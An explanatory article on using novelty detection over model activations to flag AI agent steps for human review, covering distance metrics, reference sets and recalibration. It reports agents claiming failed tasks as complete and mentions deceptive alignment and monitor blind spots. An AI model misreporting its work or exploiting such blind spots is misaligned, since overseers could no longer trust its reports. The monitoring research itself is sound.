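# Novelty detection on model activations as a trigger for human review of AI agents

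## Why an agent's unfamiliar internal states might be sent to a person

Novelty detection on activations monitors an AI agent using the lists of numbers, called activations, that its neural network computes as it works. An agent is a model that acts over several steps, for example by calling software tools or controlling a robot. A monitor compares the agent's activations with those from earlier runs that went well. When the new activations lie far from the old ones, the monitor passes the agent's next decision to a person.

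The first reason to send an agent's unfamiliar internal states to a person is that people can check a smaller share of an agent's steps as its tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tracks the "time horizon" of models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the skills that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents also still fail at half of the tasks that are as long as their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of having an algorithm score it. Hong (2026), in *How good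 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Agents that fail at a task often report it as complete. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight families of frontier models. Where only the agent could act on the records, it reported the job as complete in 44–52% of failed runs. The share was 3% in a domain where a simulated customer could independently check the state of things.

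Developers could train a classifier on past failures if they had enough examples and future failures resembled them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that future failures will. It covers eight weeks of incidents in a single production agent system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. Those defences blocked 87% of past incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. The best detector was a human reading the output. Novelty detection doesn't need labelled failures, only examples of normal operation, which any working deployment produces.

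### One decision, from activation to reviewer

An airline whose agent rebooks passengers could copy most of the monitor design in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built the monitor for nearly this job and tested it on simulated airline and retail desks, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

A passenger tells an AI agent that the airline has cancelled the morning flight to Boston and asks for the next one with a free seat. The agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, changes the ticket and replies. Before each of these actions, the model processes the whole conversation so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries.

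The monitor copies one such vector per action, at the last token before the model starts writing that action. Naagarajan and Streif chose this position because it exists at every step, whether the action is a search or a refund. The agent already computes the vector, so the monitor doesn't need to run the model again. But it does need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses telemetry, the signals visible from outside the model, in that situation, but acknowledges that activations work better for anyone who has the weights.

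Next, the airline needs a reference set of activations from runs it considers normal, so that the monitor can compare new activations with them. Naagarajan and Streif include only trusted runs, meaning runs they know succeeded. Success is easy to check in their simulation because the final state of the database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. A real airline would have to wait for some later sign, such as the passenger boarding the new flight.

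The monitor computes a novelty score, which is higher the less the new activation resembles the reference set. The score can be based on the activation's distance from the average trusted activation, its distance to its nearest neighbours in the set, or an estimate of how densely trusted activations fill the region around it. Suppose the booking lookup scores 0.9, the flight search 1.0 and the ticket change 1.6.

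Whether a score of 1.6 is high depends on a threshold, which is also set using only the trusted runs. An airline willing to interrupt one good run in ten picks the score that only a tenth of its trusted runs exceed, say 1.3. The lookup and the search score below that, so they go ahead. The ticket change scores 1.6, so the system holds it while a member of staff reads the conversation and approves the change, corrects it or takes over. Pausing or flagging an agent's decision so that a person reviews it is called escalation.

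Naagarajan and Streif scored runs after they had finished, without pausing any. They gave each run the score of its least normal step, and they recommend using such scores to rank runs for a person to review later. Pausing agents mid-run would prevent fewer failures than one might expect. When they replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, they found one in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, so there was no such action to block. Someone has to notice that the task is unfinished, for example that a passenger still has no seat.

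### What the performance figures mean

A failure is a run or step in which the agent misses the goal or does harm, whether or not its input was unfamiliar. Here are invented scores for fourteen rebooking runs, of which ten succeeded and four failed.

| Outcome | Novelty scores |
| --- | --- |
| Good | 0.71, 0.78, 0.82, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97, 1.02, 1.10, 1.19, 1.52 |
| Failed | 0.75, 1.06, 1.41, 1.83 |

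With the threshold at 1.3, the monitor raises three alerts, for the runs at 1.41, 1.52 and 1.83. It flags one of the ten good runs, so its false alarm rate is 10%. It flags two of the four failures, so its recall is 50%. Two of its three alerts are failures, so its precision is 67%. Precision would drop sharply if failures were much rarer than four in fourteen runs.

Lowering the threshold to 1.05 would raise recall to 75% and the false alarm rate to 30%. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random good run. Four failures and ten good runs make 40 pairs. The failure at 1.83 outscores all ten good runs, the one at 1.41 outscores nine, the one at 1.06 outscores seven, and the one at 0.75 outscores one. The failure scores higher in 27 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.675, where 0.5 is chance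 and 1 is a perfect ranking. The usual way to monitor an agent is to have another language model judge the transcript. Advani tried five judges with five prompting strategies on customer-service runs, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

A detector should also beat a random baseline that asks for help at a fixed rate regardless of the situation. Three random alerts among these fourteen runs would catch 0.86 failures on average, while the monitor caught two.

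### Where the method came from

Most of these detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the normal data spread in each direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the internal features of image classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method caught 90.9% of pictures from an unrelated collection, while the best earlier method caught 45.6%. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Transformers, the network design behind current language models, to spot requests that a dialogue system had no category for. It still missed some requests that resembled a known category. For example, a system with a category for sending text messages accepted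 a request to read one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a variant to activations from helpfulness data alone and tested whether harmful requests stood out. The AUROC was about 0.85 at best. Adding ten harmful examples raised it to 0.94, so labeled examples are well worth using where they exist.

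In the same year, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model produced an output for its usual reasons rather than whether the input is strange. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will stay put or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposes finding the explanation for the model's prediction in cases where the diamond really did stay, then checking whether that explanation still applies on each new input.

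Christiano acknowledged that the approach lacked an adequate notion of "explanation". In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner reported that the field still had no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and suggested building test cases without one. The research group EleutherAI tried methods that estimate how parts of a network affect its output, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Most detectors therefore still measure distance, on the hypothesis that a model working in an unusual way will produce unusual activations.

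### Three questions behind one score

A high novelty score can be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, that the model is processing it in an unusual way, or that the model is about to fail. Four invented cases from the airline show the differences between these possibilities, which people often conflate.

| Case | Unfamiliar input? | Unusual processing? | Failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passenger asks in Welsh to move a seat booked for a cello, and the agent does it correctly in the ordinary way | Yes | No | No |
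| On a routine request, the agent marks the record "rebooked" without issuing a ticket, which it has never done before | No | Yes | Yes |
| On a routine request, the agent finds the right flight by an odd route | No | Yes | No |
| On a routine request, the agent misreads a fare rule, as it always does | No | No | Yes |

The cello request is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the reference set. The model may have read a great deal of Welsh in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but the request is still OOD if no trusted run contains any. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control to its driver in a scene unlike any from training. But being OOD does not imply error. The paper also notes that novelty detection, strictly speaking, does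 not presume that a novel case is faulty or malicious, and treats it as something to learn from.

Like Christiano's vault, the faked record looks right for the wrong reason. ARC stresses that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. This matters most for deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and stops once it detects an opportunity. Its inputs might still look ordinary when it stops.

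Experiments can unintentionally confuse a change in a model's method with a change in its input. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, worked with small open models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. A detector fitted on Alice prompts is supposed to detect the change of method, but it could also score well by detecting only the new name. So they spread each behaviour over sixteen names and tested on names that were not in the detector's reference data. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, detection improved on only one task, modular addition. On the others it stayed level or got worse, in many cases much worse. Some of the earlier success probably came from detecting differences in the input.

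An agent can also fail while in a familiar state. If it misreads the same fare rule every week, its distance from normal gives no reason to stop it, and if the airline mistook some of those runs for successes, they are in the reference set too. A detector can also flag correct answers, as it did in the same experiments with Alice and Bob. One activation-based detector, which also had unlabelled test data to learn from, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, and 0.77 on questions where it gives a wrong one. Johnston and colleagues wanted a detector that responds to the change of method, so for their purposes the 0.81 is a success. A reviewer looking for wrong answers would have opened many of those alerts and found nothing to correct.

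## Which activations are read and what counts as normal

A monitor's developer has to choose which activations to record, how to combine step scores into a score for the whole run, and which runs count as normal. The same distance formula can work well or fail completely depending on these choices.

### Layers and tokens

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it computes 160,000 activations for a conversation of 5,000 tokens. Naagarajan and Streif keep one per action, from the final layer. When they tried layers 4 to 32 on a set of 165 runs, the final layer separated failures from successes best. But a developer needs labelled failures to make this comparison, and novelty detection is meant to work without them.

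They read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last one can carry information about the whole conversation. Averaging over tokens would mix in the agent's own writing, which a monitor can already read in the transcript.

Reading a single token also worked better for probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in every comparison.

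Reading activations at the last token of a reply is riskier than reading them at the last token of a prompt. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), repetition and drifting text often corrupt the activations at the end of a reply. Reading the end of the first sentence instead improved detection of false answers.

Averaging can destroy the signal altogether. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, show this with sequences of two tokens, where each activation has only two entries. Apart from a little random noise, the sequences look like this:

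| Sequence | One token | Other token | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Abnormal | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The two entries of each token have the same sign in a normal sequence and opposite signs in an abnormal one. Averaging the tokens gives identical results for both sequences, so no distance formula applied to the averages can distinguish them.

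Something similar happens with real text. Hofmann and colleagues took a model that summarises BBC news and tested whether articles from CNN and the Daily Mail could be detected as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while their own method accepted 13%. Their method learns a set of directions from normal data and, for each direction, computes a weighted average that favours the tokens pointing most strongly that way. If all tokens get equal weight, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The gain was much smaller for a model translating English into French, where the new method accepted 75% of unfamiliar inputs on average, compared with 80% for Mahalanobis distance.

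*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. When an assistant falsely claimed that a tool call had succeeded, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging over the conversation diluted their effect.

A monitor can score each token separately and keep the highest score instead of averaging, so a single unusual token is enough to raise the score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and predict a short sequence of movements. The last layer has one token per movement, and the monitor compares each token with a reference for its position in the sequence. These models generate movements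 from random noise, which would make the activations vary even for the same camera image, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample.

Detection got worse when Seligmann and colleagues used one reference for all positions. They suspect the model needs different features to predict distant movements than immediate ones. A separate reference for each position would be harder to use for written text, where the tenth token has no fixed role.

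*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads far more of the network. It looks for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) while the model is writing. It averages the activations for the last three tokens in each of eight layers, then compresses the result to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This makes the reference much easier to estimate, because a full Mahalanobis distance needs the variance of every entry and the covariance of every pair, which comes to about 8.4 million numbers for 4,096 entries but only 2,080 for 64.

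But compression can also discard the signal. When Naagarajan and Streif split their customer-service agent's activations in this way, most of the difference between failures and successes lay outside the main directions of the trusted runs. TrajGuard has an advantage here because it uses 10,000 malicious instructions as well as 8,000 benign ones, and scores whether an activation is closer to the malicious group. This means it isn't a pure novelty detector. Liu and colleagues also used jailbreak examples, separate from those in the test, to choose the eight layers.

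A developer can also choose which model's activations to read. Feng and colleagues trained a model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then measured Mahalanobis distance on its activations. This worked better than using a model that had only been pretrained. But they caution that a model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training data, which may make an unfamiliar conversation look familiar.

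### From step scores to a run score

Naagarajan and Streif score each run by its least normal step, which suits an agent that works normally until it gives up. If 39 steps score 1.0 and one scores 3.0, the maximum is 3.0, but the mean is only 1.05, close to the 1.0 of a run with no abnormal step. However, using the maximum means that one odd but harmless step can flag a whole run, and longer runs are more likely to contain such a step.

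The mean works better when a mistake makes many steps slightly unusual. Naagarajan and Streif compared four rules on 13 datasets, and the maximum was best or tied for best on only three. Here are their AUROCs for four of the datasets:

| Task and model | Maximum | Mean | Mean of top three | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline and retail service, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
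| Maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| Maths problems, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Financial questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.758 |

They kept the maximum anyway because they had committed to it before seeing the results. Choosing the best rule for each task, like choosing the best layer, would have required labelled failures. The mean of the top three is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't depend on a single step or dilute a few bad steps across a long run. Reading only the last step misses an early mistake if the agent then closes the conversation normally.

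A monitor that has to stop an agent mid-run can use the maximum step score, because the run's score crosses the threshold as soon as one step's score does. It can't use the mean score over the whole run or the final step's score, because neither exists until the run is over.

A running window also works live and is less sensitive to brief spikes. TrajGuard averages scores over eight tokens after removing outliers, blends the result with earlier scores, and raises an alert only if three steps in a row exceed the threshold. The system then pauses and has the model itself judge whether the text is harmful. Liu and colleagues tested other settings on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Alerting after a single step added 8.9 percentage points to the false alarm rate on harmless prompts, compared with 1.5 for three steps. Waiting for five steps cut the increase to 0.8 points but let through twice as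 many attacks.

Waiting for confirmation makes more sense for a harmful text, which takes many tokens to write, than for an agent that can issue a refund in one action. The refund will have gone through before two more actions can confirm that something is wrong.

How much smoothing a monitor needs also depends on the signal. Seligmann and colleagues found that their activation distance needed none. They pair it with a second signal that measures whether a robot's successive plans agree. This second signal needed heavy smoothing because robots also change plans during successful runs.

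### Which runs count as normal

For a robot trained on demonstrations of a task, the training data are a natural reference set. Seligmann and colleagues use the data from the robot's final round of training, and recording the activations takes about an hour. But a company that buys a model may not have these data. For general language models, Hofmann and colleagues point out that "normal" has no obvious definition, because these models go through several phases of training, often on proprietary data.

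Recent traffic is easier to collect, but it contains failures. Trusted runs avoid this problem if the operator can verify outcomes and the agent succeeds often enough. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 3 of 50 airline runs, and Naagarajan and Streif estimate they would have needed about a thousand runs to collect 64 successes. Successful runs may also come mostly from easy requests, in which case a hard request will look unfamiliar even when the agent handles it well.

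Naagarajan and Streif tested how much a few failed runs in the reference set would hurt detection. They started with 21 successful runs by Llama-3.1-8B and added up to nine failed ones, bringing failures to 30% of the set. The activation detector's AUROC barely changed, going from 0.842 to 0.849, while the AUROC of a detector that compared the text of whole runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They think the activation detector was less affected because its reference averages over steps, most of which are ordinary even in a failed run, while the text reference uses one vector for the whole run, including the distinctive words the agent uses when it gives up.

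This is encouraging for operators who can't verify every outcome, but in most of these failures the agent stopped too early. A mistake that the agent repeats at the same step in every run would shift the reference more.

The reference set can also be small. With five trusted runs instead of 21, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84, and with three it was 0.803. On maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often, increasing the number of trusted runs from about ten to 50 raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. A few runs are enough partly because each contributes several steps, and partly because this detector estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each entry, not the millions of covariances between entries.

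The 0.842 is probably too high, because it comes from scoring successful runs against a reference that includes them. Leaving each run out of its own reference lowered it to 0.781. An operator also needs an alert threshold, and five runs are far too few to estimate the score that only a tenth of successful runs exceed.

The variety of the reference set may matter more than its size. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and scored them with a monitor that combined their safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them, although its threshold allowed 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, it flagged 7.6%, and its average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. An airline could likewise add the Welsh request to its reference set once a reviewer has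 confirmed that the agent handled it correctly.

It is less clear whether a reference set from one domain works in another. In Naagarajan and Streif's smaller collection of runs, which had only five successful retail runs, detection across domains collapsed. In their larger collection of 660 runs, it was close to detection within each domain, and they attribute the earlier collapse to the tiny retail set. They still list as a limitation that the reference "does not transfer cleanly between domains". The favourable result covers two customer-service desks with the same agent, so it is weak evidence that a reference from airline bookings, for example, would work for programming. An operator with enough trusted runs should keep a separate reference for each domain.

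### When the agent changes

An activation only has meaning within the network that computed it. Further training changes the network's weights, so the same request produces a different vector, and a reference built before that training no longer describes the current model.

Even a modest shift in activations can overwhelm reviewers with alerts. Naagarajan and Streif's score measures how many standard deviations each entry lies from its trusted mean, then takes the root mean square of these distances, so an ordinary step scores about 1. If an update shifted every entry's mean by one standard deviation, an ordinary step would score about 1.4 (the square root of 1 + 1). Most routine actions would then exceed the airline's threshold of 1.3 and go to a person for review.

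A new prompt can have the same effect without any change to the model. The agent's instructions come before every action, so rewording them can shift the activation at every decision. A new tool usually adds a description to the prompt, and the reference set contains no examples of the agent using that tool.

Naagarajan and Streif tested only a mild change, in which the same model sampled its words more randomly. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. This drop probably understates the problem, because AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, but every run might exceed the threshold. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic rechecks, and that the reference can't be reused when the agent changes.

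In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested bigger changes on two small open models, using probes instead of novelty detectors. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did little harm. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights did much more, with 43% of the probes losing at least 0.05 of AUROC and about one in seven falling below 0.70. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered almost all of the loss, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. A novelty detector may be more fragile than a probe because its distance score responds to movement in any direction the reference covers, while a probe responds only to movement along one direction.

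Duan also found a way to repair probes without labelled data, by running the old and new models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored every probe in the repair test that needed it. The same method might work for novelty detectors, but the map could also remove differences that the detectors should flag. It also wouldn't supply examples of an agent using a tool it has never had before.

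The safer option is to collect new trusted runs, record their activations, and recompute both the reference and the threshold. The number of attempts this takes depends on how often the agent succeeds. In Naagarajan and Streif's larger collection, only 64 of 660 runs succeeded, so 20 trusted runs would take about 200 attempts. An agent good enough to deploy should need far fewer, but until it has completed them, the operator has to review more of its work by other means.

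The operator also has to check that the new runs succeeded. Otherwise, a mistake the update introduced will count as normal from the first day.

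## How Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and density detectors compute a score

A detector uses the reference set to turn each new activation into a single score. Detectors compute this score in different ways, and two of them can rank the same pair of activations in opposite order. For example, suppose each activation has two entries instead of 4,096, and the reference set contains four activations from each of the airline agent's two normal kinds of task, refunds and rebookings.

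| Task | Reference activations |
| --- | --- |
| Refunds | (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (−4, 0), (−2, 0) |
| Rebookings | (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0), (2, 0) |

The first new activation, P = (0, 0), lies halfway between the groups. It might come from a passenger who writes "cancel my flight and get me home", which the agent could treat as a request for a refund or a rebooking. The second, Q = (3, 2), lies just above the rebookings and might come from a rebooking with one odd feature, such as a seat for a cello.

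### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest novelty score is the straight-line distance from the average reference activation, which is (0, 0) here. It works badly because it scores Q, with a squared distance of 13, as less novel than (4, 0), an ordinary rebooking with a squared distance of 16. The reference activations spread widely from left to right but very little up and down, so two units upwards is more unusual than four units sideways.

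Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new activation, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each entry, and the other cells contain the covariance of each pair of entries. Covariance is positive if two entries tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relationship. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks deviations in directions where normal activations vary a lot and magnifies them where they barely vary.

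In the example, the variance is 9.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the covariance is zero, so the formula becomes x²/9.5 + y²/0.5. Q scores 9/9.5 + 4/0.5, or about 8.9. No reference activation scores above 2.9, so the detector flags Q. P scores 0, which is lower than the score of any reference activation, even though no trusted run produced an activation near P.

The covariances matter when entries move together. If two entries each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the activation (1, 1) fits the pattern and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1. The activation (1, −1) is just as far from the mean in a straight line, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 20 because its entries have opposite signs, which is rare when the correlation is this high.

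Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared straight-line and Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. On 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, straight-line distance from the safe mean had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

The Mahalanobis detector stores only the mean activation μ and the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹. Scoring one activation with 4,096 entries takes about 17 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. The main constraint is the amount of data needed to estimate the covariance matrix Σ.

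### When there are too few samples to invert the covariance

Suppose an operator has 500 reference activations with 4,096 entries each. Their deviations from the mean add up to zero, so they can point in at most 499 independent directions. The reference set has no variance in the other 3,597 directions. Inverting Σ would mean dividing by zero in those directions, so the inverse doesn't exist. The same happens in the small example if the reference set contains only (2, 0) and (4, 0). The vertical variance is then zero, so the vertical part of Q's score would be 4/0.

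Having more samples than dimensions makes Σ invertible, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose the operator estimates Σ from 8,192 samples of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian whose true variance is 1 in every direction. The smallest estimated variance will be about 0.09, so the detector will exaggerate squared deviations in that direction about twelvefold. New normal activations will have squared distances about twice as large, on average, as the activations used to estimate Σ. If the operator sets the threshold on those same activations, nearly every new step will exceed it. The operator therefore has to set the threshold on trusted runs that were not used to estimate Σ.

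Shrinkage makes the inverse usable by adding a small constant λ to every variance, which replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The detector then never divides by less than λ. Liu and colleagues do this in TrajGuard, even though they first compress the activations to fewer dimensions. If λ is very small, directions in which the reference set has no variance dominate the score. If λ is very large, the detector goes back to ranking by straight-line distance. With λ = 100 in the example, the ordinary rebooking at (4, 0) scores 0.15, which is higher than Q's score of 0.12.

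The diagonal version, which Naagarajan and Streif use, keeps only the variances and sets every covariance to zero, so it needs far fewer samples. Q scores 2.1 by their root-mean-square rule and P scores 0. However, this version can't detect when entries depart from their usual correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, it gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score.

### A separate mean for each kind of task

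P scores 0 because a single mean describes two groups badly. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their image classifiers by computing a mean for each class of image. The score is the distance to the closest class mean:

d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

All classes share one covariance matrix, Σ, which averages the squared deviations of the reference activations from their own class means. Estimating one shared matrix takes far less data than estimating one for each class.

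For the airline, the class means are (−3, 0) for refunds and (3, 0) for rebookings, and the shared variance is 0.5 in both directions. P's squared distance is now 9/0.5 = 18 from either mean, and Q's is 4/0.5 = 8 from the rebooking mean. Every reference activation scores 2, so both new activations stand out, P more than Q. The operator has to know which task each trusted run belongs to, but an airline can usually tell from the tools the agent called.

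Lee and colleagues added two steps that are harder to apply to a text agent. Before scoring an image, they changed each pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. They also computed a score at every layer and combined the scores with a logistic regression, which has to be fitted to labelled examples of normal and abnormal inputs.

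### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, including directions that have nothing to do with the kind of novelty an operator wants to find. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, show this by splitting the squared distance into one term for each independent direction:

d² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

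Here l is the deviation along a direction and λ is the variance of normal data along it (not the shrinkage constant). Each term averages 1 for normal data. With 4,096 directions, a normal activation scores about 4,096, and if the data are Gaussian, scores typically vary by about 90 either way. A deviation of five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to the score, which is easy to miss.

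Ren and colleagues found this problem in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They tested how well the detector could spot photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other categories. The activations for the CIFAR-10 photographs differed from those for CIFAR-100 in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but were much the same in the rest. Those remaining directions made up much of the total score, and the AUROC was 0.75.

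Their solution is to fit a second Gaussian to all the data, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance to it:

relative d² = d² to the nearest class mean − d² to the overall mean

Each distance uses its own covariance matrix. If a direction doesn't distinguish the classes, its variance is about the same within each class as overall, so its contributions to the two distances nearly cancel. This raised the AUROC to 0.81. The gain was larger when BERT, an early language model, had to recognise requests outside a dialogue system's categories before being fine-tuned on those categories. There, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance reached 0.98 and the relative version did no better. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the irrelevant features.

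The subtraction can also remove the signal an operator is looking for. In the airline example, P still stands out, with a relative score of 18 − 0 = 18, but Q gets 8 − 8.9 = −0.9, the same as the ordinary rebooking at (3, 1). Q is unusual in the vertical direction, where the variance is 0.5 both within each task and overall, so vertical differences cancel in the subtraction. The relative distance detects new kinds of task well, but it could miss an agent that does a familiar task in an unfamiliar way.

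No choice of directions suits every kind of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, took four image classifiers and used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose which directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. They argue that relative Mahalanobis distance has the same problem because it also uses only normal data.

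### Mahalanobis++ and the length of an activation

An activation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If activations followed a Gaussian with many dimensions, their lengths would barely vary. But Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that lengths vary a great deal in many image classifiers, both between classes and within a class.

SwinV2-B is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its long activations got high novelty scores and its short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short activations and so passed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images often passed too, because they produce little activity in the network.

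Müller and Hein's fix is to divide every activation by its length, leaving only its direction, before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, SwinV2-B's detector accepted 26.7% of unfamiliar images, down from 41.6%. Across 44 classifiers, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. They also tested 17 kinds of artificial image that should be easy to detect. With a SwinV2 classifier, the ordinary distance failed on ten of them and the normalised version failed on none.

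Normalisation didn't help three of the 44 classifiers. Two of these had been trained with a recipe that already keeps lengths close to what a Gaussian predicts. In one of them, the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

Normalisation discards an activation's length, which can be informative. In the airline example, an activation at (0.1, 0), right next to P, would become (1, 0), as would the ordinary rebookings at (2, 0) and (4, 0). An operator can use trusted runs alone to check whether normalisation is likely to help. If the activations followed a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their lengths should cluster around √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances and ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean. If the lengths vary much more than they would under that Gaussian, normalisation is worth trying. This check matters more for an agent built on a language model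 because Müller and Hein tested only image classifiers.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the normal data. It stores the reference activations themselves, measures the distance from a new activation to each of them, and sorts the distances. The novelty score is the k-th smallest:

r_k(h) = ‖h − h₍k₎‖

where h₍k₎ is the k-th nearest reference activation.

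With k = 1, P scores 2 because its nearest neighbours, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), are both 2 away. Q scores 1 because (3, 1) is 1 directly below it. Each reference activation is 1.4 from its own nearest neighbour, so a threshold at that distance flags P and passes Q, whereas the single Gaussian passes P and flags Q.

The result depends heavily on k when the reference set is this small:

| k | P | Q | Highest score of a reference activation |
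| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Both P and Q score higher than every reference activation at k = 2 and k = 3, but neither does at k = 4. Each reference activation has only three others from its own task, so its fourth neighbour belongs to the other task and is far away. An operator should therefore keep k below the number of reference activations for the rarest normal task. Setting k = 1 is also risky, because a single failed run in the reference set makes everything near it look normal.

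In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used k = 1,000 on ImageNet, where each category has about 1,000 images. When they kept only a random 1% of the reference images and reduced k to 10, the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepted rose slightly, from 38.5% to 39.2%. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the k-th.

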